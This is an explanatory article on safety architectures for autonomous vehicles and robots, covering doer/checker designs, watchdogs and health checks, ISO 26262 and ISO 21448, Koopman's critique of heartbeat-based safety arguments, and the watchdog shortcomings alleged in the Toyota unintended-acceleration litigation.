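# Partial checkers and health checks: why a passed self-diagnostic does not show that a component's calculations are correct

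## Doers, checkers and health checks

The doer/checker pattern splits the control system of a potentially dangerous machine into two parts. The doer performs the main task, such as planning a car's path or computing the command that goes to a motor. It is usually too complex to verify fully, especially when it contains machine-learned components. The checker is a simpler, more rigorously built component that can block the doer's output or replace it with something safer. Engineers also call the pair commander/monitor or actuator/monitor, and when the doer is a learned component, they often call the checker a safety cage or safety envelope.

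Many of the same systems also run health checks. A health check is any test of whether a component is running and intact, rather than whether its output is right. Checkers and health checks are both useful, but a system with both can still be unsafe.

Suppose a small delivery robot carries parcels along pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. Its doer turns camera images into a map of people, kerbs and bollards and plans a path through them ten times a second. Its checker is a short program with its own distance sensor, and it stops the wheels if the planned path runs too close to anything solid. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a similar real machine, a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. A safety monitor on the rover hands control to a simpler and safer controller when the learned controller leads towards an unsafe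 state.

### Why engineers split the system

Assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that a component is safe enough for its use, is expensive, and it costs more when the potential harm is greater. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise how this works under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they could control it. The rating determines an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, of which D is the strictest, and the level sets how rigorous and independent the development and assurance work must be. There is no established method for assuring a large neural network to level D.

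Separating the doer from the checker is a way around this. If the checker alone guarantees safety, only the checker needs the most expensive assurance. The robot's developers can then make the planner as complicated as they like and retrain it every month, because the checker blocks unsafe commands before they reach the wheels.

"The checker alone" is a slight simplification, because a checker with a broken sensor or no brakes cannot guarantee safety. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) includes the monitor, the sensor hardware, the low-level control and the actuators in the "small trusted base" on which safety rests. For the robot, that base is the distance sensor, the short program, the switch that cuts motor power and the brakes.

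A simple component can check a complicated one because, as MIT CSAIL says in describing the same project, checking a solution usually takes much less work than finding one. To find a good path through a crowd, the robot's planner has to predict where people will walk and compare a great many routes. Checking one path against the objects around it only takes some geometry. The checker also has less to establish, because it only has to show that a path is safe, and even a route to the wrong house can be safe.

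In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe the steps for a car. The commander (their doer) processes its sensor data and plans a trajectory. The monitor separately processes sensor data with simpler software and estimates which region is free of obstacles. A final block forwards the trajectory to the actuators if it lies entirely inside that region, and otherwise discards it. The design allows the commander to fail in any way, but the final block is so critical that they assume a level D component for it.

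A simple checker draws large margins around objects, so it sometimes rejects a path that a more precise one would accept. Mehmed and colleagues point out that these false alarms can be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be struck from behind. The opposite error, passing an unsafe path, defeats the purpose of having a checker. Salako and Muhammad treat the checker as a classifier with two outputs, allow and intervene, and judge each output by whether going ahead would have broken a safety condition fixed in advance. Their made-up log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed ones. In practice, interventions are hard to score because a vehicle that braked and hit nothing might have hit nothing without braking.

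The system must also respond when the checker rejects the doer's output. The delivery robot can stop and wait for help, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot, so designers add a third part, the fallback, which brings the vehicle to a safe condition. In a late 2023 report, a working group of The Autonomous, an industry network, compared architectures for highly automated driving. The ones it judged most suitable shared a doer/checker/fallback pattern, according to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving*.

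In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) state that the checker must be able to intervene in all of the doer's failure modes, and that otherwise the doer keeps some of the safety requirements. In their example, the doer is a learned component that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. The checker is a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can suppress the estimate to prevent thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself uncontrollably. This handles some of the estimator's faults, but for others, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value, Skoglund and colleagues still ask for evidence about the learned component itself.

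*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that developers often skip rigorous safety evaluation for AI components they have classed as not safety-critical, although errors in these components can still lead to hazards.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and tests

A component fails silent if it stops producing output when faulty, instead of producing wrong output. If the robot's planner fails silent, a fault leaves the wheels with no command and the robot stands still. Something must detect the fault first. In the design that Mehmed and colleagues describe, the monitor detects the fault and withholds the commander's output, so the pair fails silent even though the commander would have kept producing wrong output. It is a much stronger assumption that a doer will fail silent by itself.

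A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The robot's planner might send a one-byte message to the checker every tenth of a second, and the checker would stop the wheels after three missed messages.

A watchdog timer is the usual device for acting on a missing signal. In its basic form, it is a counter that runs down from a set value. The supervised program must restart the counter before it reaches zero, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the timer resets the computer or puts its outputs into a safe state. On the robot, a watchdog set to 300 milliseconds would cut motor power soon after the planner froze.

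A windowed watchdog also treats a kick that comes too early as a fault, which catches a program stuck in a short loop. A two-stage watchdog first makes the outputs safe, then restarts the computer if the problem persists. A watchdog with its own clock keeps working when the main clock fails. A kick ordinarily shows only that one piece of code ran on time, but designers can have the program restart the timer only after a set of internal tests has passed, so that a kick also shows that the tests passed.

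A built-in test is one that a device runs on its own hardware, memory and data, at start-up or during operation. When the robot starts up, its computer writes patterns into memory and reads them back, checks its stored program against a checksum, and confirms that each motor draws current. It repeats some of these tests during the trip because parts can break after start-up.

Two further terms measure how much a set of checks covers, and they are easy to confuse because both come out as percentages.

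Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's failures, usually of its hardware, that its tests detect. ISO 26262 defines it, in the wording that Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* gives, as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, counts only dangerous hardware failures. Schneider Electric writes the IEC version as a simple split. Let λD be the rate of dangerous failures and DC the diagnostic coverage. Then

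detected failures: λDD = λD × DC

undetected failures: λDU = λD × (1 − DC)

If the robot's computer has one dangerous hardware failure per million hours on average and its tests have a diagnostic coverage of 99%, an undetected dangerous failure occurs about once per hundred million hours. Watchdogs count toward this coverage. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* explains that IEC 61508 recommends watchdogs for controlling hardware failures that disrupt the order in which a program runs, and limits the coverage a designer may claim for each type of watchdog.

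Property coverage has a different denominator. A safety property is a condition that must always hold for the system to be safe; the robot must, for instance, always be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. Property coverage is the share of a system's safety properties that a checker actually checks. Suppose the robot has four:

- it keeps its stopping distance from obstacles
- it stays below its speed limit
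- it enters a road only at a crossing and only when the way is clear
- its battery stays within a safe temperature

A checker that looks at distance and speed has a property coverage of one half. The same robot can have a diagnostic coverage of 99%, and improving the hardware tests to 99.9% would still leave road crossings unchecked. Property coverage only counts properties and does not measure risk, since the unchecked half may well include the way the robot is most likely to kill someone.

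### Four questions a check can answer

It helps to sort checks by the question each one can settle.

1. Is the component running?
2. Is its hardware intact?
3. Does it behave as its design says?
4. Is this output right and safe?

Heartbeats and plain watchdogs only check whether a component is running. Suppose the robot's camera feed freezes but the planner keeps working. The planner still completes its loop every tenth of a second, sends its heartbeat and resets its watchdog on time, but it is planning from the same old picture. After four seconds at full speed, the robot has travelled six metres along the pavement since that picture was taken, and a child may have stepped into its path.

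Built-in tests check whether the hardware is intact. Every test can pass, with no stuck memory cells and a processor that adds correctly, and the robot can still steer the wrong way. If a programmer has confused left and right in the code that steers around bollards, the processor will carry out the faulty instruction and turn the robot into the bollard. A checksum will not catch the mistake, because it shows only that the stored program is the one the developers installed, and that program already contained the mistake.

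Conformance with the design is a harder thing to establish, and developers rely on reviews and testing for most of it. Yet a component can be operating as designed, in the sense that it behaves exactly as the design specifies, when the design is unsafe. The stopping distance makes a good example. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

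Suppose the designers measured a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared on dry paving and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second the formula gives 0.3 + 0.75, or 1.05 metres, so they require the planner to leave that much room. On wet leaves the brakes produce only half that deceleration, so the robot needs 0.3 + 1.5, or 1.8 metres. The planner still leaves 1.05 metres, as specified, and the robot hits the obstacle even though no part has broken and the code follows the design.

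The car industry has separate standards for these two kinds of trouble. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO 26262 as fault-oriented, meaning that it deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies. Skoglund and colleagues explain that these are performance limits, such as limits on what a sensor can make out, or gaps in the specification, and that either can cause hazardous behaviour under certain triggering conditions. Wet leaves are one such condition, and a robot with no malfunction can still encounter them.

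The remaining question is whether the path now being sent to the wheels is right and safe. The other three questions are about the component, and a good answer may hold for hours or, in the case of the design, for years. This one is about a single output and comes up again a tenth of a second later. To answer it, a check has to compare the output with information about the world that does not come from the doer. A checker that measured the wheels' grip could reject the path that leaves 1.05 metres on wet leaves, but one that used the planner's figure for dry paving would repeat the planner's error and approve it.

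A large advantage of an output check is that it can reject a bad path without knowing the cause. Whether the fault is a frozen camera, swapped steering or an optimistic braking figure, the path still passes too close to something solid, and a checker with good information of its own can reject it for that reason. Health checks are still useful, partly because they can find a failing part before it produces a bad path. But they give evidence about the doer's condition, and passing them doesn't show that the path is safe.

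Designers can lose track of these distinctions in two ways, which *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists as pitfalls in safety arguments for autonomous vehicles. They can rely on a checker that covers only some of the safety properties while treating the doer as if it had no part in the others. They can also have the checker supervise the doer's health check and take a pass as proof that the doer's calculations are correct.

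## The driverless-vehicle safety argument built on self-test and heartbeat

Koopman, Kane and Black collected these pitfalls in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019). The paper, written for a safety symposium in Bristol, deals mainly with safety cases for autonomous ground vehicles. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Koopman and his colleagues had seen good and bad safety cases, and they described mistakes that had turned up in many of them. They drew on this experience rather than a survey, so the paper shows that developers make these mistakes but not how often.

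### The argument, premise by premise

In the vehicles they discuss, the doer is the "autonomy layer" and the checker is the "safety layer". Developers want to show that the autonomy layer cannot cause an accident however badly it malfunctions. The argument that *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* criticises runs roughly as follows:

1. If the autonomy layer malfunctions, either its self-test detects the fault or its heartbeat stops.
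2. When either of these happens, the safety layer takes over and makes the vehicle safe.
3. The safety layer conforms to a functional safety standard, so it will take over reliably.
4. Therefore, no malfunction of the autonomy layer can cause harm.

The safety layer acts only when the autonomy layer fails its self-test or misses a heartbeat. If the autonomy layer goes wrong while passing its self-test and sending its heartbeat, the safety layer will do nothing. The safety layer may well take over within milliseconds of a missed heartbeat, and its developers may have followed the standard exactly, but the argument still depends on the claim about detection, which amounts to assuming that the autonomy layer fails silent.

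Koopman, Kane and Black show how easily that assumption fails when the heartbeat comes from a timer interrupt. A timer interrupt is a signal from a clock circuit that makes the processor pause its current work, run a short routine and then resume. Programmers often put regular jobs in such a routine because it runs on time however busy the main program is. This is a defect in a heartbeat, because the routine keeps sending the safety layer its message even if the planning software has crashed. Meanwhile, the steering and motors may still be following the last command they received. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres every second in this state.

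Developers can fix this mistake by sending the heartbeat from the planning loop itself, once per completed plan, and the watchdogs in production cars supervise software more closely than a bare heartbeat does. A heartbeat sent this way would catch the crash but not software that still runs and produces incorrect results, which is the other possibility the paper mentions.

The self-test is meant to fill this gap, but it also detects only some faults, partly because the test itself can be faulty. For example, a fault that corrupts the comparison at the end of a test can make every result a pass. The source cited for partial detection is Hammett's *Design by extrapolation* (2001), which compares fault-tolerant architectures in aircraft and spacecraft. Aviation engineers have long measured the coverage of self-tests. *Measurement of fault latency in a digital avionic miniprocessor* describes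 experiments in which researchers emulated a flight computer's processor down to its logic gates, injected randomly chosen faults, and determined what share a typical self-test program detected.

A rough calculation shows how much detection the argument would need. Suppose the autonomy layer produces a dangerously wrong output once per thousand hours, and the self-test and heartbeat together catch a share c of these. Then the rate of undetected dangerous outputs is

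10⁻³ × (1 − c) per hour.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives the target for random hardware failures at level D as 10⁻⁸ per hour. To match it, c would have to be at least 99.999%. If c were 99%, the rate would be a thousand times the target. The starting rate is invented and the target was not written for software errors, but the calculation shows why "partial" is a serious objection when nobody has rigorously verified the doer.

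Developers could try to save the argument by building an autonomy layer that actually fails silent. They would then have to treat that layer as safety-critical, and avoiding that was a main reason for splitting the system.

### Command override and permissiveness

The heartbeat design is an example of a broader mistake that Koopman, Kane and Black call command override, in which the doer can override the checker even though the designers believe that only the checker is safety-relevant. The heartbeat design allows this by default, because the autonomy layer's commands go to the wheels as long as the layer looks healthy. In other designs, engineers add an override on purpose because the checker is too cautious.

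Suppose a car is 1.9 metres wide and its checker requires 40 centimetres of clearance on each side. The checker will reject any alley narrower than 2.7 metres. The doer has a more detailed map and finds that the car fits through a 2.4-metre alley with 25 centimetres to spare on each side. The designers don't want the car to turn back unnecessarily, so they let the doer send a message, paraphrased in the paper as "trust me, this is OK". One day the doer misplaces a wall by 60 centimetres and measures 2.4 metres where the real gap is 1.8. It sends the same message, and the checker lets the car through.

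These designers wanted more permissiveness, which LAAS-CNRS, a French research laboratory, defines as a monitor's ability to ensure safety without reducing what the system can do. Let S be the set of situations that are safe, and C the set that the checker accepts. For the checker to guarantee safety, C must lie entirely within S. A simple checker achieves this by keeping C small, with wide margins that are quick to compute. A more permissive checker fills more of S, but it needs more complicated calculations to keep C within S. An override accepts situations outside C based on the doer's output, and no verified component then ensures that they are within S.

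Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that designers have to accept a trade-off between a simple checker that sometimes restricts the system unnecessarily and a more permissive one that is more complex. With the more complex checker, more of the system needs high-integrity development.

Designers can improve this trade-off without an override. In *SMOF*, Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) start from a hazard analysis and define a safety margin, so that the monitor can act before the system reaches a dangerous state. Formal verification software then generates the rules that link what the monitor observes to how it intervenes. They applied the method to a mobile robot arm that works alongside people. Sometimes the software finds no suitable rules. According to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a later summary from LAAS-CNRS, this is often because a general demand for permissiveness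 is hard to meet. For example, a monitor that can only cut a robot's power may be able to guarantee safety only by keeping the robot still.

One remedy is to specify the tasks that the robot must be able to carry out and require the monitor to allow them. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* takes this approach, and in its case study this let the software find more strategies. The LAAS-CNRS group has also studied how software could suggest new interventions for the monitor. In both approaches, the checker still makes the final decision.

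### How an unchecked property makes the doer safety-relevant

Even a system with no override relies on the doer for any safety property that its checker does not check. The delivery robot's checker enforced distance and speed but did not cover road crossings or battery temperature. If the planner sends the robot across a road in front of a van, no other component will stop it. The robot is safe at crossings only if the planner handles them correctly, so the developers need evidence that it does.

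*Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* says that such a design "implicitly trusts the Doer" to be free of certain classes of defect. These may include defects in the requirements. If nobody wrote down that the robot must give way to cyclists on a shared path, the planner's developers may never have tested for it, and the checker's developers would have had no reason to add a rule for it.

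Under the rules of ISO 26262, a checker that covers nine properties out of ten removes less than nine tenths of the problem. Schildbach explains that engineers score exposure from 0 to 4 and severity and controllability from 0 to 3, then add the scores, provided none is zero. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. In a highly automated car, the controllability score will generally be 3, the worst, because the person inside may be unable to take over. A requirement also inherits the highest level of any safety goal it serves.

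Suppose a robotaxi's checker covers nine properties but not giving way to emergency vehicles. If engineers score the hazard of failing to give way as 3 for exposure, 3 for severity and 3 for controllability, it is rated level C, and the part of the doer that handles emergency vehicles inherits that level. Checking the other nine properties doesn't lower it, but it does mean the developers need high-grade evidence about the doer for one property instead of ten. The developers still cannot class the doer as irrelevant to safety.

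The hazard is real. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren and lights on. The collision injured a passenger.

Koopman's later work fits this reasoning. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he proposes that engineers treat safety as satisfying many constraints at once rather than optimising a single figure for risk, so meeting most of the constraints does not make up for violating one. He makes the same case in *Embodied AI Safety*, a talk that shares its title with his 2025 book.

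### Why a passed health check shows "at best" operation as designed

The other pitfall is to have the checker supervise a health check on the doer. This looks like a doer/checker pair because a rigorously built component is checking something, but it checks only the doer's condition. Koopman, Kane and Black write that a pass means "at best" that the doer is operating as designed, since the health check may have missed a fault. Even a perfect health check would have passed the delivery robot on wet leaves. Nobody has verified the doer's design rigorously enough to find such errors, because the checker was supposed to make that unnecessary.

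The car industry's standards make the same distinction. ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen quote it, defines malfunctioning behaviour as failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". They point out that judging a system against its design intent implicitly assumes that a system which implements its design perfectly will be safe. Schildbach notes that the safety of the intended behaviour is a major challenge for automated vehicles, though it is either trivial or of minor relevance for traditional functions such as airbags and stability control.

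This definition of a malfunction excludes the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector whose designers chose a range unsuited to the conditions in which the car will drive.

Suppose the designers specify a detection range of 60 metres for city streets. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop. It will detect a stationary lorry 30 metres too late, yet every self-test on the detector will pass because the detector meets its 60-metre specification.

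Koopman and Widen also mention a real case. The US road safety regulator oversaw a recall of a driving automation system that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, in violation of traffic law. The system could do this without any component failing, and a health check that compared the software with its design would have found that they matched.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 does not treat such insufficiencies as faults because they call for different measures. More frequent memory tests, for instance, will not lengthen a detector's range. Developers must therefore keep two sets of safety work consistent with each other. The distinction is also easy to lose track of in practice. In the 2019 paper, Koopman and colleagues report widespread confusion about the words "fault" and "failure", especially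 when the real cause is a gap in the requirements or a vehicle that has left its intended environment.

Both standards are being revised. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and drafts of its replacement have reached the enquiry stage, when ISO's members vote and comment. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* was at this stage in October 2026. The current edition of ISO 21448 is still the first, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). A second edition was a working draft in July 2026, and ISO describes its scope in the same terms as that of the first.

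This exposes a further weakness in the original argument, whose conclusion covers only malfunctions. Even flawless fault detection would not address the harm that an autonomy layer can do while working as its developers intended. The safety layer's conformance to a functional safety standard does not address that harm either. According to *Pitfall*, also from the 2019 paper, anyone who argues from conformance to a standard must also show that the standard is comprehensive enough.

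### Assume the doer is malicious

Koopman, Kane and Black suggest a thought experiment to find out whether a design has a hidden dependence on the doer. They count everything that the developers have not classed as safety-related, including sensors and actuators, as part of the doer. They then assume that the doer knows every detail of the design and is trying to cause the worst harm possible. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-relevant and needs a sufficiently high level of integrity.

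The heartbeat design fails immediately against a malicious autonomy layer, which would report that it passed its self-test, keep its heartbeat regular and drive into a crowd. If the design has an override, the autonomy layer would declare the crowd safe to drive through. Against a partial checker, it would satisfy every property on the checker's list and violate one that is missing from the list.

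The experiment can also reveal problems in how engineers have connected the parts. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations*, describe vehicles whose emergency stop, the "big red button", feeds into the main autonomy computer instead of an independent shutdown mechanism. A malicious doer would ignore the button. A similar problem can arise when a doer and checker share a computer, because the doer might overwrite the checker's memory or take up all the processor's time. According to Schildbach, ISO 26262 requires all the software on a shared computer to meet the highest level that any of it needs, unless the developers can rule out such interference.

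A checker that covers every path the car might take can also fail the test. The malicious doer could wait until the car is on a railway crossing and then propose an absurd path, so that the checker stops the car there. Schildbach observes that the first edition of ISO 26262 relied on an unstated assumption that switching off a faulty function leaves the vehicle in a safe state, and that this assumption does not hold for automated vehicles. Stopping in the wrong place is a known problem for robotaxis. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents, reported by San Francisco's fire department, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. They note that a vehicle may cause such interference by immobilising itself to avoid a crash.

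One objection is that accidental faults are not adversaries. A flipped bit or a coding slip is not chosen to defeat the design, and many of the failures that a malicious doer could cause would otherwise need an extraordinary coincidence. If so, the test makes engineers spend money on failures that will never happen. The objection is partly right, because heartbeats and self-tests do catch many ordinary crashes, and a vehicle that fails the thought experiment might run for years without an accident.

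Koopman, Kane and Black reply that anyone who claims that harm is unlikely in practice must support the claim with strong evidence. The objection could still hold, but the developers would have to prove it, which is hard for a complex doer. Schildbach points out that software, unlike hardware, does not fail randomly. Its errors usually come from mistakes in requirements or code, so every vehicle with the same software has the same error and can fail under the same conditions. Testing provides some evidence, but elsewhere in the 2019 paper Koopman and colleagues warn that a system debugged until it passes a test suite is free only of the bugs that the suite can find. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Developers with strong enough evidence that their doer will not cause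 harm would already have done much of the work required for a safety-relevant component.

The objection also overstates how much bad luck is needed. In the timer interrupt example, one ordinary crash produces a regular heartbeat and a dangerous command, which is the behaviour a malicious doer would choose. Tuning could have a similar effect. If developers adjust a learned planner until the checker intervenes less often, they may favour paths that violate unchecked properties, because those violations never trigger an intervention.

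### Systems that certify themselves

Koopman, Kane and Black want an autonomous system's safety to rest on something outside the doer. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, give the system itself a much larger role. Regulators certify a machine for the conditions its makers foresaw, but a robot that inspects oil rigs or wind turbines wears out, and its surroundings change. Recalling it after every change would often be wasteful, since many changes do not affect safety. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose that the robot keep assessing whether it is still within the bounds of its certification. It would detect when it was leaving those bounds and try to keep the problem from getting worse, but it would not certify itself for new conditions.

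The robot does this using several models, including a self model that describes its components and how each should behave. If a sensor should deliver 20 readings a second and delivers only 10, the robot can detect that the sensor has malfunctioned. This is a health check. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the harder case in which readings arrive on time but are wrong, perhaps because the sensor has lost its calibration. The robot might detect this if its self model describes what the data should look like, but it could still miss a wrong reading that looks normal.

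The safety model contains the assumptions, limits and mitigations from the robot's safety case, and runtime monitors compare the robot's state with them. What it adds to a health check is a link between the condition of a part and a requirement that must hold. In their example, a drone must send its flight status to its operator at least once per second:

always, within 1 second: send(flight status, operator)

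The self model states that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send to and receive from the operator. When the drone's health monitoring reports a damaged antenna, a monitor concludes that the drone cannot send and therefore can no longer meet the requirement. The monitor then alerts the agent, the program that makes the drone's high-level decisions. The agent may establish that only receiving has failed, find another way to continue, or make an emergency landing. An ordinary health check would have reported the damage without identifying the affected requirement.

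The example also has weaknesses. Under the rule as written, a broken antenna means that the drone cannot do both things, but it does not follow that the drone cannot send. The monitor's conclusion is therefore too strong, though it errs on the safe side and the agent can correct it. The requirement also covers only whether a message goes out. A drone that reported the wrong altitude every second would satisfy it, just as a planner with a frozen camera keeps up its heartbeat. The designers could also require the reported altitude to be accurate, but the monitor would then need its own information about altitude, which would make it an output check.

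How much the safety model adds therefore depends on which properties it contains. Fisher and colleagues want it to cover the robot's surroundings and proposed actions as well as the state of its parts. A model that did so using independent information would do much of what a good checker does.

The design would fail the malicious-doer test, because the agent controls all the models and decides how to respond to the monitors' alerts, which a malicious agent could ignore. But Fisher and colleagues do not claim that the agent is irrelevant to safety. They want an agent that makes its decisions and reasons explicit, so that engineers can verify it formally. To verify the whole system, they propose modeling an environment in which any part may fail at any time and using software to examine every state that can result. This is a coherent alternative to the doer/checker split, because it verifies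 the decision-maker instead of trying to avoid that work. It seems much better suited to an agent that follows explicit rules than to a large neural network.

Fisher and colleagues had not yet developed or deployed the architecture they present. They expect to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from large, informal safety cases would be extremely complex. They note that developers usually assume that a robot's middleware, the software connecting its components, is correct. They also acknowledge that any finite model of the real world is likely to be wrong somewhere, and that because the monitors come from the original safety case, they will not cover any hazard it omits.

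## Car control computers: watchdogs, task supervision and three-level monitoring

In most modern cars, a computer reads the accelerator pedal, works out how much power the driver wants, and uses an electric motor to open the throttle, the valve that lets air into a petrol engine. A fault in that computer could make the car accelerate against the driver's wishes, so carmakers supervise its software as it runs.

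### Alive, deadline and logical supervision

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes the common software standard for car computers. Under its scheme, programmers place checkpoints in their code, and the running code reports each checkpoint to a monitor as it gets there. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2022) defines three tests that the monitor can apply to these reports:

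- Alive supervision counts how often the code reaches a checkpoint, to establish whether a periodic function is running as often as it should.
- Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, and detects when the second never arrives.
- Logical supervision compares the order of the checkpoints with the order in the design.

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023) has the same three.

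Suppose a function turns the pedal position into a throttle angle every 10 milliseconds. It has four checkpoints: start, pedal read, angle calculated, and angle written. The monitor checks that the function starts nine to eleven times in every 100 milliseconds, takes between one and four milliseconds to finish, and reaches the checkpoints in that order. A programmer then misplaces a decimal point in a scaling constant, and the function returns an angle ten times too large. A driver who presses the pedal lightly should get 8 degrees but gets 80, which is almost fully open.

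The function still starts ten times in 100 milliseconds, so it passes alive supervision. Multiplying by the wrong constant takes as long as multiplying by the right one, so the function finishes in its usual two milliseconds and passes deadline supervision. It also reads, calculates and writes in the specified order, which is all that logical supervision requires. The monitor receives the checkpoints the code has reached, but not the angle. AUTOSAR's glossary reflects this limit by defining health monitoring as supervision "for correct timing and sequence".

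Logical supervision has a further gap where the code branches. The monitor checks that the code takes exactly one branch, but not whether it is the right one for the conditions at the time. If a corrupted flag sends the function down the cruise-control branch when it should be following the pedal, the sequence is still permitted.

Designers can also choose how much lateness to tolerate, so that one slow cycle does not restart an engine computer. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of System Health Monitoring* (2021) describes a scheme in which a function that misses its expected count is first marked "failed" and becomes "expired" only when the errors reach a set limit. A missed deadline or a wrong sequence makes it "expired" at once.

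AUTOSAR has a fourth kind of supervision, which checks reported conditions such as the supply voltage or the result of a memory test. Designers could also use it to report the result of an output check, such as comparing the throttle angle with the pedal, but they would have to write that check themselves. In AUTOSAR's own example, a sensor program compares several sensors to decide which readings are plausible, and the supervision functions separately check that the readings arrive on time. The sensors are treated as available only if at least one of them passes both checks.

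### The Toyota throttle dispute

If the evidence in an Oklahoma lawsuit is right, even plain alive supervision would have been better than the watchdog in the 2005 Toyota Camry. The lawsuit was part of a long dispute over complaints that Toyotas had sped up by themselves. In August 2009, a Lexus, made by Toyota, passed 100 miles per hour in San Diego and crashed, killing all four people inside. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, reports that the crash was blamed on a floor mat that trapped the pedal. The crash led to wider investigations, and Toyota recalled cars for loose mats and sticking pedals.

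The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), brought in NASA to examine the electronics. NASA's engineers found no electronic fault that explained the complaints. In 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". His statement went further than NASA's findings. According to Koopman, the NASA team worked to a tight timeline with limited information and did not exonerate the system. The team also mistakenly credited the 2005 model with error-correcting memory, apparently because Toyota had told them it had this. NASA's reports contain no analysis of the software in the separate monitor chip meant to check the main processor.

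The lawsuit concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Neither recall covered the car. At the trial in October 2013, Koopman and Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, testified for the plaintiffs. Barr states in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that lawyers for people suing Toyota had hired him. His team spent about 18 months with the source code in a secure room, under confidentiality agreements. Koopman did not see the code. Much of what the public knows about the watchdog therefore comes from experts on one side of a lawsuit, and outsiders cannot check it against the code.

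### What the watchdog could miss

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's testimony, describes a main processor that ran 24 tasks, all of which were supposed to keep running. One of them, known at the trial as Task X, calculated the throttle command every 8 milliseconds and stored it in memory. A motor control task read the stored command and moved the throttle. If the operating system stopped running Task X, the motor control task would keep using the last command, and pressing or releasing the accelerator would have no effect.

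A watchdog should detect when a task dies. *Toyota's killer firmware* explains that in a system with many tasks, every active task should have to check in before the watchdog is restarted. On the Camry, a timer interrupt restarted it, the same flaw as in the timer-driven heartbeat described earlier. Barr concluded that the watchdog could never detect the death of most tasks. It also allowed the processor to be overloaded for up to 1.5 seconds, and the software discarded most of the operating system's error codes. Barr rated the watchdog in Toyota's 2005 Prius more highly.

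Barr listed what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped while the others kept running. The results came from analyzing the code and testing vehicles, and Toyota's own expert ran some of the tests.

| Response to the death of one task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog reset the engine computer | 1 |
| Another electronic check stalled the engine | 2 |
| The engine stalled mechanically | 2 |
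| Another check acted, but only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 |
| Nothing detected the death in at least one test | 15 |

The table reflects badly on the watchdog, but not all 15 undetected task deaths would cause a loss of control of the car. Eight were in tasks that switch the spark on or off in a single cylinder, and losing one of those would probably make the engine run roughly. Task X was the dangerous one, and it belongs to the group of four in which a check depended on the driver.

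In this check, called the "brake echo check", the main processor reported the state of the brake pedal to the monitor chip, which could detect a mismatch once the real pedal changed and the report did not. If the driver was already braking, even lightly, when Task X died, there was no mismatch to detect until the driver released the brake completely. A driver whose car is surging forward is unlikely to do that. In one test at about 45 miles per hour, no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds. In another, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour passed 90.

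Drivers could not rely on the brakes to stop the car either. Pumping the brake pedal with the throttle open uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes. Koopman cites NHTSA measurements in which holding a car against a fully open throttle took an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal once the vacuum was depleted, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with the vacuum intact.

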